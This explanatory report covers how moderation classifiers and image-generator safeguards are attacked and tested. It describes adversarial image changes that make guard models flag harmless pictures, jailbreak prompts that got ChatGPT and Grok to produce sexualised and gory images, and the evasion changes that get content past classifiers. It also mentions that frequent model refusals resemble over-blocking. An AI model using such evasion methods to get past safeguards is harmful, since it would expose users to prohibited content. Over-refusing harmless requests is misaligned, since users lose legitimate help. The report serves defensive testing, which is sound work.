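Someone can also alter a harmless picture so that a guard model flags it. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, describe how an attacker might post such pictures online, where other people download them and use them in requests to an AI service. The service then refuses those requests, even though they are harmless.

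The researchers altered 100 everyday photographs from each of two public collections. They made small pixel changes that brought the guard model's internal representation of each photograph closer to those of many unsafe images. They then paired each photograph with ten realistic requests, such as removing the background, that they had not used to make the changes. The table shows how often the models flagged these harmless combinations, as a range over the two collections.

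| Guard model | Smaller pixel changes | Larger pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4–80.5% | 82.8–84.3% |
| LlavaGuard 1.2 | 74.0–77.5% | 78.7–79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard 1.2 | 78.4–80.6% | 83.2–85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4–72.8% | 75.6–77.2% |

Attackers could also choose which harm Llama Guard falsely detected. When the researchers tried to make it label harmless photographs as violent crime, they succeeded 80.6% of the time, and for sex-related crime 79.8%. A service that restricts accounts over certain categories might therefore restrict a user's account over a picture of a landscape. The researchers describe the changes to the photographs as imperceptible, but they support this with sample pictures and a computed measure of difference, not a test with people.

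The false alarm rate on the unaltered photographs was at most 0.4%, but Shi and colleagues had selected photographs that Llama Guard classified as safe and replaced any request that triggered an alarm. The low rate therefore doesn't show that guard models rarely raise false alarms. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) warns against that conclusion and reports a guard model that blocked 76 to 81% of harmless texts chosen to be difficult.

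The attack requires the guard model's weights, which are public for models such as Llama Guard but not for the large commercial services. Pictures made to fool one of the four models triggered an alarm in another only 0.7 to 3.7% of the time.

Normalising the images helped only partly. On one collection, with the smaller changes, the rate for Llama Guard fell from 78.4% to 71.2% after JPEG compression, 67.0% after Gaussian blur and 61.4% after average smoothing.

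These results suggest that some repairs for evasion would make false alarms worse, although Shi and colleagues did not test this. For example, lowering the threshold lets an attacker get a harmless picture flagged with a smaller change. Raising the picture's harm score from 0.05 to a threshold of 0.5 requires increasing its log-odds by 2.9, while reaching a threshold of 0.3 requires an increase of 2.1.

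Blocking a picture whenever any one check raises an alarm gives the attacker more targets. If a service checks both the original and a smoothed copy under this rule, smoothing can't reduce the number of blocked pictures, because the original still triggers an alarm 78.4% of the time. Requiring alarms from both versions would lower the block rate to at most 61.4%. Requiring alarms from two different guard models would lower it to at most 3.7% if the attacker had prepared the picture for only one of them. But requiring two alarms also makes evasion easier, because a harmful picture then has to get past only one of the two checks. Sending pictures that trigger only one alarm to a person reduces both risks, but someone who spreads enough altered photographs could fill the moderators' queue with harmless pictures.

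## Testing for gaps before release

Before release, developers can look for gaps that a repair leaves or creates by testing combinations of harm category, input type and kind of change to the content. They can plan these tests in a grid with one cell per combination. The table groups changes that have got content past classifiers in earlier tests.

| Kind of change | In text | In a picture |
|---|---|---|
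| None | The original message | The original picture |
| Surface damage | Misspellings, added spaces | Noise, blur, changed colours |
| Same meaning in another form | Paraphrase, insinuation, coded words | A painting instead of a photograph |
| Harmless surroundings | Friendly text around the message | Words blended into an ordinary scene |

Combining these four rows with four harm categories and three input types (text, pictures, and pictures with text) gives 48 cells. The tester needs the unaltered items to tell how many misses the change caused. The tester also needs harmless items for each harm category, such as recovery posts for self-harm, to measure false alarms.

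A service that buys moderation can fill in the same grid by running posts that its own moderators have already judged through the provider's interface. It should first check the provider's documentation for harms the classifier doesn't cover, such as hate in images for OpenAI's model, and mark those cells as gaps regardless of test results.

### Experts, crowds and automated search

Expert red-teamers are most useful for finding changes that nobody had thought to put in the grid. In June 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British company that sells red-teaming, told the BBC that an innocent-looking prompt made ChatGPT produce sexualised and gory images. The prompt didn't name any such subject, so a classifier that read only the prompt would have had little to flag. OpenAI added safeguards, but the researchers said small further changes got past them, according to *ChatGPT can be made to generate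 sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, the BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. A month later, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the method also worked on SpaceXAI's chatbot.

When experts get content past a classifier, the result shows where a gap is but not how often content gets through it, because experts keep trying until something works. There are also few of them, and they may not know the slang or dialects of a service's users.

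Crowdworkers are a more varied group of testers. When they wrote messages to fool a classifier over several rounds, they soon replaced obvious insults with figurative language. But they are unlikely to attempt technical attacks, and few will know the coded language used in self-harm communities. Judging who is at risk also takes clinical training.

A program can make thousands of attempts at evasion and repeat them on each new version. Its results depend on the judge, usually another model, that decides whether an attempt has succeeded. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with human labels on pictures from four image generators. The researchers work for White Circle, a company that sells AI security. NudeNet found 5 to 24% of the pictures that people had labelled as explicit nudity. InternVL2, a general vision-language model, found 79 to 95%, but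 people had given that label to at most 35% of the pictures it flagged.

A search guided by a poor judge can score well by producing outputs that the judge wrongly counts as violations. Three earlier search methods had success rates of 100%, 73% and 52% by their own measures. When Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored the results with a judge they had checked against human labels, the rates fell to 0%, 6.7% and 0.3%, although the 0.3% is a share of images rather than prompts.

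A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety. Three other methods produced no human-confirmed nudity from DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI generator, while White Circle's own system succeeded with about 13% of its prompts. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate above 50% on the same generator. The two rates may not be comparable, because "NSFW" can include pictures that White Circle would not count as explicit nudity.

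Developers can combine these methods or bring in outsiders. OpenAI (2025) tested the safeguards of GPT-4o's image generator with prompts from three sources, including manual red-teaming by outside testers. Black Forest Labs (2026) had another company, Cinder, red-team its FLUX.2 image generators before each of five open-weight releases. Testing before release is especially important for open-weight models because a developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

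### The same request with and without a picture

To compare text-only and multimodal inputs fairly, a tester needs the same request in both forms. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) had 26 experienced red-teamers write 726 prompts, half text-only and half combining text with a picture. Each multimodal prompt had a text-only counterpart that used the same strategy. The prompts asked for help with illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, so the study has no separate results for self-harm, sexual content or hate.

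The researchers, who work for the data-labelling company Appen, submitted every prompt to four models and collected 2,904 answers. The red-teamers could revise a prompt after a refusal, which made the test partly adaptive. Seventeen annotators then rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written them. Annotators who had also written prompts did not rate the answers to those prompts.

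In a follow-up, the same researchers gave the 726 prompts to four successor models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for prompts with pictures, then for text-only prompts.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 8% / 30% | GPT-5: 27% / 26% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 7% / 14% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19% / 20% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 61% / 64% | Pixtral Large: 50% / 60% |
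| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 45% / 32% | Qwen Omni: 35% / 34% |

The table uses the original rates for the older models. The follow-up's text gives different rates for some of them, but the changes it reports roughly fit the original rates.

Ford and colleagues define the ASR as a share of prompts, but their figures match the share of individual ratings above "not at all harmful". Their figures therefore include answers rated only mildly harmful, which on this scale means a negligible impact. If only ratings of "moderately harmful" or higher counted, GPT-4o's rate for text-only prompts would fall from 30% to 24%.

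The changes between versions are also less certain than they look, because 17 annotators rated the first set of answers and only 12 rated the second. A stricter group could make a new model look worse. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between annotators, but having the second group re-rate some of the old answers would have been a more direct check.

These are rates of harmful answers, so they don't predict how often a moderation classifier would miss the same prompts. Pictures could even have the opposite effect on a classifier. A chatbot that can't read a harmful request in a picture will probably give a harmless answer, which counts as resistance in this study, but a classifier that can't read the request will probably let the picture through, which counts as a miss. GPT-4o's low rate for prompts with pictures is therefore no evidence that pictures are safer for a moderation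 service, and GPT-5's rate could be higher partly because it reads pictures better.

The study's design is still useful for testing classifiers. Its paired prompts could test a classifier that screens requests, and its rated answers could test one that screens replies. Keeping the prompts fixed also allowed comparisons between versions. The follow-up attributes Claude's low rates largely to frequent refusals, which are similar to over-blocking by a classifier. Only a test with harmless requests would expose either problem.

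### How many items each cell needs

The margin of error shows how many flagged items a cell needs:

95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / flagged items)

With 50 flagged images and a measured attack success rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. With 1,000 flagged images, the margin is 2.5 points. A margin of 5 points requires 246 flagged images.

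To get 246 flags, a tester would need many more images for some harms than for others. At the recall that Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured for OpenAI's model on generated images, it would take about 360 violent images but about 1,650 self-harm images, which is far more than UnsafeBench has.

Self-harm is also rarer than violence. If uploaded images had the same mix as OpenAI's random text sample from 2022, the tester would have to search about 75,000 uploads to find the violent images and 1.8 million to find the self-harm ones. Self-harm is therefore likely to be among the categories measured least well, even though failures to detect it can be among the most serious.

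Active learning, which helped OpenAI find rare training examples, could hide the gaps the test is meant to find. Generated images are easier to obtain but may not resemble what users post. Testers could also search posts that users have reported or ask moderators who specialise in self-harm for examples.

A tester can apply several edits to the same original images, so the grid doesn't need 246 new images for every cell. Using the same images also makes comparisons between edits more reliable. Asking more people to rate each item makes the labels more reliable, but it can't replace additional items. Ford and colleagues' 47,408 ratings cover only 363 pairs of prompts.

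A perfect result also has a margin. If none of the tested items gets past the classifier, a useful approximation is:

highest plausible ASR = 3 / flagged items

If a test of 50 flagged images finds no successful evasions, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 6%. On a service that receives many thousands of such images, that would mean a large number of misses.

### OpenAI's results by category

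Some developers publish their own tests. OpenAI introduced a new image generator on 8 September 2026 in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. Several moderation layers check the request and any uploaded picture before generation, then the finished picture before the user sees it.

For its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran a fixed set of prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. The table shows how often the whole system let a prohibited picture through.

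| Category | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Political content | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Other wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
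| Everything else | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

The rates are low partly because the generator often responded to a harmful prompt with a harmless picture, so the moderation layers had nothing to catch. OpenAI also reports how many unsafe attempts those layers blocked, which allows an estimate closer to a classifier's recall:

share blocked = blocked attempts / (blocked attempts + prohibited pictures shown)

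For Sunburst, this gives 99% for sexual content, 96% for violence, 95% for self-harm and 78% for other wrongdoing. The real shares could be lower, because some blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures.

The card gives percentages without counts, but the self-harm figures are consistent with 265 prompts, of which four produced a prohibited picture with Images 2.0 and three with each new version. The sexual content figures are consistent with 193 prompts, with four failures for Images 2.0 and one and two for the new versions. If those counts are right, the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% means only three fewer prohibited pictures.

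OpenAI reports that none of the changes in the table is statistically significant. Its test, the exact McNemar test, considers only prompts that had different outcomes with the two generators. If six prompts changed and all went in the same direction, the probability of a result at least that one-sided by chance would be:

p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03

That is below the usual limit of 0.05, but with five prompts, p is 0.06. So if Images 2.0 failed on only four self-harm prompts, even a successor that failed on none could not have shown a significant improvement. A rise from four failures to eight would not have been significant either if the four original failures remained. "No significant change" is therefore weak evidence that protection against self-harm images stayed the same.

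OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) shows what each of the previous generator's moderation layers caught. A model checked each picture ten times for violations of OpenAI's policies. The "thinking" mode reasons and can use tools before it makes a picture.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break the policies | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
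| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Safe results, out of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In thinking mode, the checks missed 12.5% of the prohibited pictures, about three times the share they missed in standard mode. The generator itself produced far fewer prohibited pictures in thinking mode, which kept the total low and makes the two modes look equally safe in the last row. A company that wanted to use the same checks with another generator would need the recall figures, not the 99%.

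The results also support using two checks. If the checks had failed independently, about 20 prohibited pictures would have gotten past both in standard mode and about 56 in thinking mode, close to the actual 27 and 58. The checks probably had fairly separate weaknesses because one examined the request and the other the picture.

The two cards also give different results for the same product. In April, Images 2.0 let through 27 of 3,112 prohibited pictures, or 0.9%, in standard mode. In September, OpenAI gave its rate as 1.64%. The prompts, the judge or the safeguards may have changed, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Sunburst, the new generator, looks worse at 1.09% than Images 2.0 did in April, but slightly better than it did in September. An old version therefore needs to be retested alongside the new one.

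### Newer image generators and nudity

White Circle, by contrast, found that OpenAI's newer image generator broke nudity rules more often than its predecessor. The company counted a model as failing a prompt if at least one of three pictures broke the rules. GPT-Image-2.5-Flare failed on 7.8% of the prompts, up from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2, the model behind Images 2.0, according to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*. Google's Nano Banana 2.1 failed on 20.7%, up from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2.

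The share of individual pictures that broke the rules may be much lower, because each prompt had three attempts. For Flare, it could be from 2.6% to 7.8%, depending on how often the same prompt succeeded more than once. But the three attempts can't explain the increase if White Circle counted both versions the same way. If it also used about 500 prompts per generator, as its usual budget allowed in the original study, random variation is an unlikely explanation too.

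On OpenAI's own sexual content prompts, Flare had half the failure rate of Images 2.0, though this was probably only two failures instead of four. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, while White Circle searched for ones that worked. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that companies often fix the weaknesses that known prompts expose. A new version can therefore do better on known prompts and still be easier to get past with new ones. The two companies may also have tested different safety settings or defined violations differently.

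White Circle has a commercial interest in showing that generators need more protection, and its own researchers labelled the pictures in the original study. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, the company suggests that the retest results may reflect more capable generators being better at following unusual instructions, or that developers may have put more effort into capabilities than into safeguards. It has not proved either explanation. OpenAI and Google had not answered Ars Technica's questions about the results when Watson published its report.

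EURweb's retest figures cover only nudity, but the original study also covered other harms. The table shows the share of prompts that produced a prohibited picture.

| Harm | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

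Self-injury had the lowest failure rate of the five harms on DALL·E 3 and the highest on Nano Banana 2. A developer therefore can't assume that two systems have the same weak spots. These rates measure failures of whole systems, so a low rate may come from the generator's training rather than its classifiers.

Most of the figures for harms other than nudity are estimates:

estimated rate = rate according to the automated judge × share of its flags that people confirm

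For hate on DALL·E 3, this is 69.9% × 0.47 = 32.9%. The method leaves out violations that the judge missed, and it depends on labels that people often disagreed on. On DALL·E 3's pictures, Fleiss' kappa was 0.38 for self-injury and 0.24 for hate, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity. Some of the human checks relied on a single annotator. A different model wrote the prompts for self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3, so DALL·E 3's low self-injury rate isn't strictly comparable with the others.

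### What providers disclose and what the law requires

The news site Infobae reports that Dmitrii Kharlapenko, a White Circle researcher, criticised the lack of agreed minimum standards for testing image generators. The company's founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent tests, because developers currently evaluate their own systems and set their own standards. White Circle could profit from such a rule, but its results differ from OpenAI's, which is a good reason to have more than one tester.

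Independent testing is hardest for child sexual abuse images, because it is usually illegal to possess them. A service that buys a classifier for these images can't legally test it on them and has to rely on what the provider discloses. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers disclose far too little, and that each child-safety classifier should have a model card, a short document that describes its intended use, performance and limitations.

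Buyers often can't find out how a classifier works. Some developers train their models on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The combined method can miss a picture in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. A buyer who knew that a classifier worked this way could send more of those pictures to human reviewers. François and colleagues suggest that cards report separate results for photographs and AI-generated images, and error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region. They count fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen abuse images, so providers have faced little pressure from competitors to publish such figures.

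They also argue that buyers need to know how a classifier distinguishes posts that discuss self-harm from posts that promote it, because overly aggressive detection can put young people who seek support under surveillance. To be useful against evasion, a card would also have to give the ASR for each harm, input type and kind of change, along with the number of flagged items, the threshold and the model version.

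Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks every year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider how their moderation systems influence the risks and whether people deliberately manipulate the service. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services and services that host users' content to assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, the risks to children. They must assess these risks again before making a significant change to their design or operation, which could include replacing a moderation classifier. Neither law sets a maximum evasion rate.
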